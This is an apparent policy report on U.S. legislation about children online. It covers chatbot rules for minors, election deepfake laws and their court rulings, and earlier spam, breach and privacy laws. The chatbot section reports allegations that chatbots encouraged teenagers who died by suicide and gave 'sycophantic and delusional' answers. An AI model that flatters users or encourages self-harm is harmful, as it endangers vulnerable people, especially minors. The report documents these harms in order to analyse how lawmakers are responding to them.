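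Senate rules add to the delay. Three quarters of senators have co-sponsored S. 1748, so Thune could almost certainly get the 60 votes needed to override Paul's objection. But he has little reason to use floor time on a bill that House leaders say they will not accept. Without a Senate vote, House leaders face less pressure to negotiate. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, who opposes the duty of care, predicted in August that even Senate passage would be a struggle with so few days left.

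Combining bills has also held back the less disputed parts. Both chambers have passed a version of COPPA 2.0, but the House passed its version only as part of the KIDS Act, so the dispute over KOSA is delaying the privacy bill. The Senate could send COPPA 2.0 back to the House as a separate bill, though House leaders might object to losing the most popular part of their package.

Congress might settle the dispute over the duty of care the way it settled the others. Negotiators were able to adjust the wording on state law and on a platform's knowledge by degrees, and parents' groups and the attorneys general had made clear what they wanted. Negotiators could narrow the duty of care in a similar way, for example by applying it to compulsive use and leaving eating disorders to the default settings. That would meet much of the free-speech objection and still give the FTC power over the features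 that parents complain about most. Blackburn and Blumenthal have not publicly offered this, and House leaders have not said they would accept it. Golin said in August that the two sides, after four years, were "closer than we have ever been before", and he was probably right.

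## Chatbots and minors

In 2026, Senate committees approved three bills on children's use of AI chatbots, with no recorded vote against any of them. The House passed chatbot rules as part of the KIDS Act. None of these measures has become law, while at least 14 states have enacted chatbot laws since the start of 2025. The federal bills differ on which products to cover and on whether to ban minors from some chatbots or let parents decide.

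### The deaths, the hearing and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after confiding for months in a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Court documents allege that the chatbot encouraged him, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, and in January 2026 the companies told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Juliana, a Colorado girl, began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

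Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. His case makes these bills harder to draft because a law limited to companion apps might not cover ChatGPT, which is a general assistant.

Garcia and the father of Raine testified on September 16, 2025 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Dawn Hawkins called for age limits in written testimony (*Testimony of Dawn Hawkins*, 2025). The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbot companies the same month. Forty-two attorneys general later warned that "sycophantic and delusional" answers might break consumer protection and children's privacy laws, according to *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026).

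Families and officials are already suing under existing law. Kentucky's attorney general sued a companion chatbot company for allegedly failing to protect minors, and private plaintiffs have added claims such as wrongful death and infliction of emotional distress, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

### The GUARD Act: a ban for minors

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, six weeks after the hearing. Bereaved parents joined them at the press conference (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The bill has 20 sponsors, 13 Democrats and 7 Republicans. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026.

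The committee first narrowed the bill. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both versions. The original would have required an account and age verification to use any AI chatbot, even for an adult asking for a recipe. The amended bill requires this only for "AI companions". Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account 180 days after enactment and keep it frozen until the user proved they were an adult. They would also have to bar minors from AI companions, even with a parent's approval.

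Every chatbot would still have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The bill would also make it a crime to offer any chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or "solicits, induces, or coerces" them to kill or injure themselves. The original wording also covered chatbots that "encouraged" or "promoted" suicide to users of any age, which is harder to separate from protected speech. The committee raised the maximum fine for each offense from $100,000 to $250,000, and the maximum civil penalty by the same amount.

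The GUARD Act has been on the Senate calendar since May 11, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Its House companion, H.R. 8623, still uses the original, broader language, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*. Even if both chambers took up the bill, they would have to agree on one text.

### The CHATBOT Act and the House package: parental control

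Two days before the Judiciary Committee's vote, Ted Cruz introduced a bill with a different approach, with Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff and Republican John Curtis. Under the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced, a child under 13 would need a family account run by a parent, and a teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account. Parents with a family account could limit their child's time with the chatbot, turn off notifications and rewards, control how long the chatbot remembers conversations, and read every conversation. Each setting would default to its most protective option.

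The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote on August 5, at the same meeting as KOSA. The amended bill would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to keep obscene material from minors and to stop chatbots from assisting suicide, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor has a family account, alert the parents. The bill's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank.

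The committee approved a second chatbot bill that day, Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. It would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long companies keep and use a minor's conversations. Cruz argued that parents should be able to allow longer memory because it helps with tasks such as language learning, while Maria Cantwell said unlimited memory was a risk to children (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The committee also approved a bill on AI toys, which mainly orders a study and recommendations.

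The KIDS Act requires parental controls for AI chatbots, according to Roll Call. That is closer to Cruz's approach than to Hawley's. The package's chatbot provisions are held up by the dispute over KOSA's duty of care.

Members have kept adding proposals. In June, Curtis and Schiff introduced a broader chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A month later, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed to stop chatbots from having romantic conversations with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). At least five Senate chatbot bills on protecting minors now compete for the same floor time.

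Hawley's and Cruz's bills could both become law, so that minors would be banned from using companions and would need parental consent for other chatbots. But Cruz's bill would let a parent allow a 16-year-old to use a character app, while Hawley's would not. Cruz voted for the GUARD Act in the Judiciary Committee, so he may not object to a ban. Neither sponsor appears to have proposed combining the two bills.

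### What counts as a companion

*The Chatbot Moment* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that tracks privacy law, found eleven approaches to defining a chatbot in state and federal bills. The definitions most relevant here differ in whether they depend on what a chatbot does, what it can do, or what its maker designed it for.

- The original GUARD Act defined a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like answers and is designed to encourage or facilitate the simulation of friendship, emotional interaction or therapy.
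- The amended GUARD Act covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two further tests. It must either show persistent affection or engage with the user's "emotional disclosures", or else have a lasting persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.
- The CHATBOT Act does not use the idea of a companion. It covers services whose main function is to provide an open-ended chatbot, but not chatbots limited to a narrow purpose, such as customer service, or to education.
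- California's law, SB 243, covers a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots used only for customer service or business tasks, and some bots in video games and voice-controlled speakers.
- New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

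The table applies each definition to a general assistant with memory, an app whose characters befriend users, and a store's customer-service bot. The answers are interpretations of the texts, since no court appears to have ruled on any of the definitions.

| Definition | General assistant | Character app | Customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, original | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |
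| GUARD Act, amended | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| California | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered if it does nothing else |
| New York | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The GUARD Act is hard to apply to general assistants. Suppose a 15-year-old uses one for chemistry homework and one evening writes that her parents are divorcing. If the assistant replies warmly and asks how she is coping, it has engaged with an emotional disclosure, but lawyers could easily disagree about whether it has also simulated "emotional interaction." If it has, the Act would require the company to verify every user's age and bar her from the assistant, even for homework.

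A company that guessed wrong could face a penalty of up to $250,000 per violation. To avoid this, a company could check everyone's age or make the assistant refuse to discuss feelings, though a refusal might leave a distressed teenager with a worse answer. The EFF argues that the definition is so ambiguous that cautious companies would block young people from many other AI tools. The Tech Policy Press article supports the bill's liability for sexual conversations and self-harm but says the definition needs revising.

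New York's test is clearer but easier to avoid. A company could remove the unprompted emotional questions, keep everything else and probably fall outside the law. The law's definition might also have missed the kind of product Adam Raine used. The GUARD Act partly solves this by applying its criminal provisions to every chatbot, whether or not it is a companion. If its drafters relied more on those provisions, they could define companions narrowly without leaving assistants unregulated.

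The customer-service bot is also less clearly exempt than the table suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that California's definition might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. If a store's bot built on a general model chats about a customer's bad day, it is arguably no longer used only for customer service. Under the GUARD Act, being able to talk about other subjects would not make a store bot a companion, but the bot would have to open every conversation with the warnings about professional advice.

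Large companies have the most to gain from exceptions. The CHATBOT Act's "primary function" test would probably leave out a chatbot built into a social network or search engine, even if children used it as they would a separate app. According to McQue, technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

### Age checks and the alternatives

KOSA's critics worry that it would lead platforms to check ages, but the GUARD Act requires checks outright. A company could not rely only on a birth date the user typed in. It could accept government identification, or an age that a bank, app store or device maker had already confirmed from identification. The second option would let many adults avoid sending documents to a chatbot company. The company could keep data from the check only as long as it needed to and could not share or sell it. EFF objects that the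 bill gives users no way to appeal a mistaken age estimate.

The CHATBOT Act, like KOSA, does not require age checks and uses a similar test for when a company knows that a user is a minor. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues, as critics of KOSA do, that companies would check ages anyway. But the pressure to do so would be weaker than under a direct requirement.

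Parental consent also has drawbacks. A parent with a family account could read everything a teenager wrote, including messages about abuse at home, and a teenager who knew this might not ask for help. The consent rule for teenagers applies when they create an account, so a 14-year-old might avoid it by using a chatbot that does not require an account.

Safety advocates have criticized a similar gap in state bills. Arizona's bill limits its rules for children to "an account holder who is a minor", according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, an article about chatbot bills with similar wording. The U.S. House's *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026) would similarly require chatbot companies to tell "minor account holders" that they are talking to AI.

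Some critics of age checks would regulate the product instead. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who works for a technology policy think tank, recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose argues that many bills copy ineffective ideas from social media regulation, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose's recommendations would still let children use companion apps, and Hawley's supporters see that use as the harm itself.

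### The states moved faster

New York and California enacted companion chatbot laws in 2025, before Hawley introduced his bill. New York passed its law as part of the state budget, the kind of must-pass bill that sponsors in Congress look for. Both laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have safety protocols, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. California adds protections for minors and lets injured people sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Neither state bans minors from using companion chatbots.

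By June 2026, eleven states had laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, and Hawaii's governor was expected to sign another (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, 2026). Nine of these laws came in 2026. Maine, New Hampshire and Utah had passed narrower chatbot laws in 2025. Lawmakers in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). At least 7 percent of them became law within months, compared with 2.6 percent of bills in Congress over two years. Democrats introduced 53 percent of the state bills tracked by March and Republicans 46 percent, so bipartisan interest does not explain why the states passed a larger share of bills than Congress.

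Ambrose warns that the state laws could become a patchwork that makes compliance difficult, but so far they vary less than that suggests. Eichen and Leong, lawyers who advise companies, say the new laws "are more alike than they are different" and share the same basic structure. This weakens the argument that companies urgently need a single federal rule, though a state could still pass a ban like Hawley's.

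There is little evidence yet on whether the state laws protect children. Most of California's provisions took effect only in January 2026, and no one appears to have published a measurement of their effect on self-harm or on minors' use of companions. That effect will be hard to isolate because companies changed their products at about the same time. Character.AI, for example, stopped minors from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Under California's law, companies must begin reporting to the state's suicide prevention office in July 2027, including on how often they refer users to crisis services.

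## Deepfakes in elections

Thirty-one states have laws on election deepfakes, but Congress has passed none. The two main federal bills divided a Senate committee by party in 2024, unlike the later Senate bills on chatbots. Since 2025, federal judges have ruled against state laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, and much of their reasoning would also apply to a federal law.

### A ban, a label and a party-line vote

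Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate Rules Committee until January 2025, sponsored both bills. She introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in September 2023 with Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrat Chris Coons, according to *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (Hawley's office, 2023). The bill would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. Media counts as deceptive if it would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression from the original, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1213 (119th) Bill Overview*. The bill exempts parody, satire and news broadcasts, MeriTalk reported.

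The AI Transparency in Elections Act would let campaigns use AI but require them to label ads substantially generated by AI. Klobuchar introduced it in March 2024 with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. According to *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads* (Murkowski's office, 2024), minor changes such as cropping and color editing would not need a label, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) would have to deal with violations quickly.

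The Rules Committee approved both bills on May 15, 2024, along with a third on AI guidelines for election offices. Axios (2024) called them the first major AI bills to get through a committee that year. Hours earlier, a working group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had named election bills a top priority. Schumer wanted to pass AI bills one at a time as each gained support, rather than in one large package, so these bills were an early test of the narrow approach.

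The official 9-to-2 vote on the ban and the labeling bill understates the opposition to them. No Republican on the committee supported either bill, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. The official count leaves out proxy votes, and several absent Republicans, including Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz, voted no by proxy (Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*).

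Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, argued that the bills burdened speech and defined AI so vaguely that speakers could not tell whether they risked a penalty. She also said the bills would override state law in an area that states should control. Klobuchar answered that her bill applied only to federal elections and would not affect the 14 or more states that already required some form of labeling. Democracy Docket also quoted an argument for leaving the matter to states because their laws might get an ad removed faster than federal enforcement would.

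Senator Amy Klobuchar said the bills had significant support from both parties in the rest of the Senate and in the House, but few Republican senators had co-sponsored them. The ban had three Republican co-sponsors, Hawley, Collins and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, according to Klobuchar's office. With those three and all 51 members of the Democratic caucus, it would have had 54 votes, six short of the filibuster threshold. The labeling bill had one Republican sponsor. That summer Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass both bills, and Schumer told the Senate that both had bipartisan support and should pass (Congressional Record). A Republican senator objected, which blocked the bills, and they expired in January 2025.

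On March 31, 2025, Klobuchar reintroduced the ban as U.S. Congress' *S. 1213* (2025), with Hawley, Coons, Collins and Michael Bennet but without Ricketts. It went back to the Rules Committee, by then chaired by McConnell, who had voted against it. It was still there in June 2026, when LegisLetter's *S. 1213* listed none of the committee's nine Republicans as co-sponsors. The labeling bill appears to have no successor in this Congress.

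Two California Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, took a different approach in July 2026 with the AI Ads Act. Federal law already forbids candidates from fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent. According to *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, the bill would extend this ban to AI-generated content, drop the requirement that the misrepresentation be damaging, and write FEC recommendations into law. The bill may be easier to defend than one that creates a new offense, because it builds on an existing one, but neither lead sponsor is a Republican.

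### Which agency should act

The parties also disagreed over which federal agency had the authority to act. The FEC enforces campaign finance law, including the rules on disclosing who paid for an ad. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasters and telephone calls, but not what campaigns post online.

The FCC acted first, after a January 2024 robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to stay home from the primary. In February it declared that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices, and it later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million. In May its Democratic chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed that television and radio stations ask advertisers whether a political ad contained AI-generated content and tell the audience if it did.

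Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chair, objected that the FCC's proposal intruded on the FEC's jurisdiction and would confuse campaigns just before an election. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, thought the two agencies could work side by side. Cooksey had a reasonable point about coverage, since the same ad would need a disclosure on a local television station but not on YouTube. But the FEC left that gap in place in September 2024, when it declined to write a new rule and stated that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

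The FCC never completed its rule, and Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who had opposed it, became chair in January 2025. Campaigns therefore went into the 2026 midterms without federal rules on AI in elections, as Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

### What the states passed

Klobuchar counted at least 14 states with election deepfake laws in May 2024, and *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) puts the number at 31 on the day of the midterms. The 31 include Montana, where Republicans control the legislature, so the party split in the Senate does not reflect a general Republican refusal to regulate election deepfakes.

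If a campaign makes a realistic fake video of its opponent promising to close the county hospital, a ban makes it illegal to distribute the video if it meets the law's definition. A disclosure rule lets the campaign run the video with a label saying the speech never happened. Many states combine the two by banning deceptive media unless it carries a label, which works as a disclosure rule with a penalty.

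Bans on deceptive media and labeling rules also cover different ads. In July 2026 a political ad showed Governor Gavin Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks California's next governor, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). A rule requiring labels on all AI-generated ads would cover it, but a ban on deceptive media probably would not, because few viewers would think the scene was real.

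### The two California rulings

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own campaign. Elon Musk reposted it on X, and California Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes on September 17, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (*Kohls v. Bonta* (2024)). X, Rumble (a video site) and the Babylon Bee (a satire site) also brought challenges.

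AB 2655 required large platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, then remove or label what people reported. On August 5, 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 overrode the whole law (Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025)). The law allowed lawsuits against platforms for failing to remove or label other people's posts, a kind of liability that Section 230 bars. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against online services, so Mendez did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

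California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. The challengers' brief, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), asks the court to uphold the ruling on Section 230 and also argues that the law violates the First Amendment. FIRE and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press filed briefs supporting the challengers. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

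AB 2839 applied to the people who posted the content. It banned distributing realistic fake media about candidates, election officials or voting equipment if it was reasonably likely to damage a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such media could sue. Satire was legal only with a label. Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

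Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections. He also found that it favored one viewpoint, because it banned fake videos that made a candidate look corrupt but allowed ones that made the candidate look heroic. California compared the law with the rules against defamation and fraud. Mendez answered that those rules generally require actual harm and let only the injured person sue, whereas AB 2839 punished speech that might cause harm and let almost anyone sue.

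Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing the Biden robocall. The law failed because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would not be enough. The alternatives he listed were lawsuits under existing defamation and privacy law, public education, and fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes. He also rejected the labeling rule for satire, because the required text would fill the screen in many videos and "kill the joke".

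The opinion is weakest on fact-checking. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract them, and a correction is of little use if a fake appears the night before an election. Mendez relied on the burden of proof, which strict scrutiny puts on the state. A legislature that had studied the alternatives and documented why they failed would be better placed to meet that burden. Not all advocacy groups sided with the challengers, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center supported California in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). California's appeal does not appear to cover AB 2839, so the ruling on that law stands, although it does not bind judges in other cases.

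### Rulings in other states

| Law | What it does | Latest ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Makes platforms remove or label deceptive election media | Section 230 overrides it (August 2025) | On appeal |
| California AB 2839 | Bans harmful deceptive election media | Violates the First Amendment (August 2025) | Struck down |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Bans deceptive election ads unless labeled | Violates the First Amendment (January 2026) | Struck down |
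| Montana SB 25 | Requires labels on negative AI ads | Probably violates the First Amendment (September 2026) | Blocked for the challengers only |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Bans deepfakes meant to influence elections | Challenger waited too long (February 2026) | In force |

A court can strike down a ban even if it allows labeled media, as happened in Hawaii. The state's law exempted ads with a disclaimer, but the disclaimer had to be at least as large as any other text and stay on screen throughout a video. Judge Shanlyn Park's reasoning, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes at length, was much like Mendez's. The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help people identify deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state may not restrict speech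 because doing so is cheaper. She also found the law too vague, because it punished people for disregarding a "risk" of changing how someone votes, which a speaker cannot easily judge in advance.

The Montana case involved cruder material. A political committee sent out flyers that added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photos of candidates, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Three candidates complained, and the state's campaign regulator began investigating. The law required disclaimers on negative ads with AI-generated content (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026)), and Judge Susan Watters found that it discriminated by viewpoint. Following a recent Supreme Court decision on the scope of injunctions, she protected only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, so Montana could still enforce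 the law against everyone else during the midterms. Opponents may therefore have to sue several times to stop a law that a judge already considers unconstitutional.

Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes stayed in place during a lawsuit because the state legislator challenging it waited 16 months before asking a court to block it. The Eighth Circuit held that the delay undercut her claim of urgency, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Another judge used the same reasoning against xAI in its challenge to the state's ban on nudify tools. In August, the Babylon Bee's lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) filed a court challenge to New Mexico's disclaimer law.

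### What a legislature can still pass

The Section 230 ruling limits only the states, so Congress could create an exception to Section 230 and require platforms to remove election deepfakes, as it required them to remove sexual images under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But the First Amendment rulings limit Congress as well.

The federal ban avoids two of the faults that Mendez found in AB 2839. It exempts satire without requiring a label, and it lets the depicted candidate sue rather than every viewer. But it singles out speech about candidates and does not require proof that anyone was harmed, so a court that followed Mendez would probably strike it down.

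The labeling bill has a better chance in court because it would treat flattering and hostile ads alike and would cover only paid political ads, which already have to name their sponsors. Courts usually review sponsor disclosure rules under a more lenient standard than strict scrutiny. Mendez refused to apply that standard to labels on satire, so the bill's sponsors could not count on it. Still, a short notice on a campaign's own television ad is much easier to defend than a label covering a comedian's video.

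Mendez also suggested narrower laws, including a ban on false statements about when, where or how to vote. Powers Gardner and Cleland favor narrow rules too, and argue that laws written around a technology go out of date. A bad actor can get around a tight definition by switching tools, while a loose one may cover ordinary photo editing. A rule on voting information would cover a cloned voice giving the wrong election date. It might not cover what Los Angeles County's registrar reported after California's June primary, when people used AI to alter real footage of ballot counting to support false claims of fraud.

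California lawmakers were working on new rules in August 2026, and Utah lawmakers plan to consider some in 2027 (Rikard-Bell, 2026, *It’s too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out*). If Klobuchar reintroduces the federal ban next year, Republicans who oppose it on free-speech grounds can cite the California and Hawaii rulings, which came after they first voted against it.

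## Older technology laws: privacy, spam and data breaches

Regulation of spam, data breaches and consumer privacy began the way regulation of deepfakes and chatbots did. A few states passed laws, more followed, and companies asked Congress for a single national rule. Congress passed a spam law six years after the first state did. It has never passed a general law on data-breach notices or consumer privacy, although California passed a breach-notice law in 2002 and a privacy law in 2018.

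| Subject | First state law | Federal law | States with a law at that point | Lag | Floor or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1997 (Nevada) | CAN-SPAM Act, December 2003 | 36 | 6 years | Ceiling, except for state laws against deception |
| Nonconsensual sexual images | 2004 (New Jersey) | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | All or nearly all | 21 years | In effect a floor |
| Data-breach notice | 2002 (California) | No general law | 50 since 2018 | 24 years so far | Undecided |
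| General consumer privacy | 2018 (California) | No general law | 22 in June 2026 | 8 years so far | Undecided; recent bills were mostly ceilings |

The two subjects on which Congress has passed a law took an average of about 13 years, but that average leaves out the two on which it hasn't. Across all four, Congress passed two federal laws in a combined 59 years of waiting, a chance of about 3 percent a year for each subject. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 12 percent. The chance also varies greatly with circumstances, as the last months before the CAN-SPAM Act show.

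### Spam: a strict state law with a start date

Congress began working on spam legislation almost as early as the states did. According to *Junk E-Mail*, a Congressional Research Service report (Smith, 2004), the House and Senate each passed a spam bill in 1997–98 but never agreed on one. In the next Congress, the House passed another bill but the Senate did not act. In the Congress after that, two House committees approved substantially different versions of the same bill, and neither became law.

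The early state spam laws were manageable for marketers. *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (Ford, 2005) reports that 32 states banned at least one kind of false information in spam, such as a forged return address, and 21 required senders to let people opt out. A company could comply with almost every state's law by using one template with accurate contact details, honoring opt-out requests and, for a few states, labeling the message as an advertisement.

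California made that strategy "unworkable" in September 2003, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned* (2003). Its new law, due to take effect on January 1, 2004, banned unsolicited advertising to or from any California email address unless the recipient had agreed in advance or already did business with the sender. Individuals could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. An Ohio shop emailing a purchased list of 50,000 addresses would not know which ones belonged to Californians, and if 1,000 did, a single mailing could cost it the full $1 million.

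The Senate passed the CAN-SPAM Act by 97 to 0 on October 22, about a month after California enacted its own spam law. The House passed an amended version by 392 to 5 on November 21, and both chambers approved the final text by unanimous consent. President George W. Bush signed it on December 16, and it took effect on the day California's law had been due to start. Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004) says California "forced" the marketing industry to lobby for a weaker federal law that would override the state's. The head of one Colorado email marketing firm said his clients had worried about California's law, and that orders for January came in within hours of the news from Congress.

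California's law probably explains the timing of the federal law and its ceiling on state rules better than it explains why Congress acted at all. In October 2002, almost a year before California acted, the Direct Marketing Association, the industry's trade group, gave up on self-regulation and said it would seek legislation. By one filtering company's count, spam grew from 8 percent of email in January 2001 to 56 percent in November 2003. Delaware already had an opt-in law too, but it caused no comparable rush in Congress. California had far more email users, and its law let each of them sue.

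The politics were also unusually easy because both the large companies that sent spam and those that had to carry it wanted a law. America Online and Microsoft, which paid to store and filter the messages, praised the Act, as did marketers. State attorneys general objected that it had too many loopholes, and consumer groups wanted an opt-in rule, but no senator was willing to block the bill for either group.

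The Act lets a company email anyone until that person opts out, as long as the message has an honest subject line, accurate routing information and a physical postal address. It overrides any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except for any part that prohibits "falsity or deception." The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under it, but ordinary recipients cannot.

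Ford argued that the exception would save many state rules and the private lawsuits that enforced them. Federal appeals courts later read the exception more narrowly. The Fourth Circuit held in 2006 that it did not protect state claims over minor errors in an email, and the Ninth Circuit took a similar view in 2009. Companies therefore waited years to learn how much state law the Act had overridden.

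The Act did little about spam at first. Seven months after it took effect, an email security company found that only 1 percent of spam complied with it. John McCain, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had said he would vote for the bill and take credit for it, "but will it make much difference? I don't think so."

### Data breaches: fifty state laws and no federal one

California's 2002 law requires companies to tell residents when someone has obtained certain unencrypted personal information about them, such as a Social Security number. It took effect in July 2003 and became well known in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as customers had obtained records on about 145,000 people. ChoicePoint had first notified only Californians, because no other state required it. Attorneys general elsewhere demanded notices for their residents too, and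 about 20 states passed notice laws that year. In 2018, Alabama became the last state to pass one.

Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, introduced a breach-notice bill in the Senate in 2003. The House passed one by voice vote in December 2009, but the Senate did not take it up. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved another in 2015 by 29 to 20, with most Democrats opposed because it would replace stronger state laws. Forty-seven attorneys general asked Congress that summer not to override their laws.

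State breach-notice laws differ, but a company can usually obey all of them at once. Colorado and Florida give it 30 days to notify people, and Texas gives it 60. A retailer that loses customer records in all three states can write to everyone within 30 days and include whatever details the strictest state requires. Companies would still like one rule, because they pay lawyers to work this out, but no state's law threatens their business as California's opt-in rule threatened bulk email.

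The spread of state laws also left consumer groups with little reason to bargain. Once every state required notice, a federal ceiling could improve people's protection only if it was stricter than the strongest state law. Congress had dealt with health records in 2009, and bank regulators had issued guidance on breaches, so some of the most sensitive data already had federal rules.

A federal law can still be worth passing when every state already has its own. Almost every state had a law on nonconsensual sexual images when Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the Act added a takedown duty that states could not easily impose. By contrast, a federal breach-notice law would have given most people only another version of the notice they already received.

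### General privacy law: a 53-to-2 vote that led nowhere

The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in June 2018, was the first general state privacy law. It let people see the data companies held about them, ask for its deletion and opt out of its sale. Like the state's spam law, it came from the largest state and had a fixed start date, in this case January 2020. Businesses again asked Congress to override it, but this time Congress did not. Companies had 18 months to prepare, compared with three for the spam law, and they could still operate under an opt-out rule. From January 2019, Democrats controlled the House under a Speaker from California, Nancy Pelosi.

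The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) came closest to settling the parties' dispute over federal privacy law. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for a product or another permitted purpose. Republicans accepted a limited right for individuals to sue, and Democrats agreed to override most state privacy laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022.

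Two California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, cast the only votes against it. The committee had rejected Eshoo's amendment to let states pass stronger laws. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's attorney general and its privacy agency also opposed the bill. They argued a ceiling would stop California from responding to new technology and would replace rules its voters had approved in 2020. In September, Pelosi said the bill did not guarantee Californians the protection they already had, and she did not schedule a vote.

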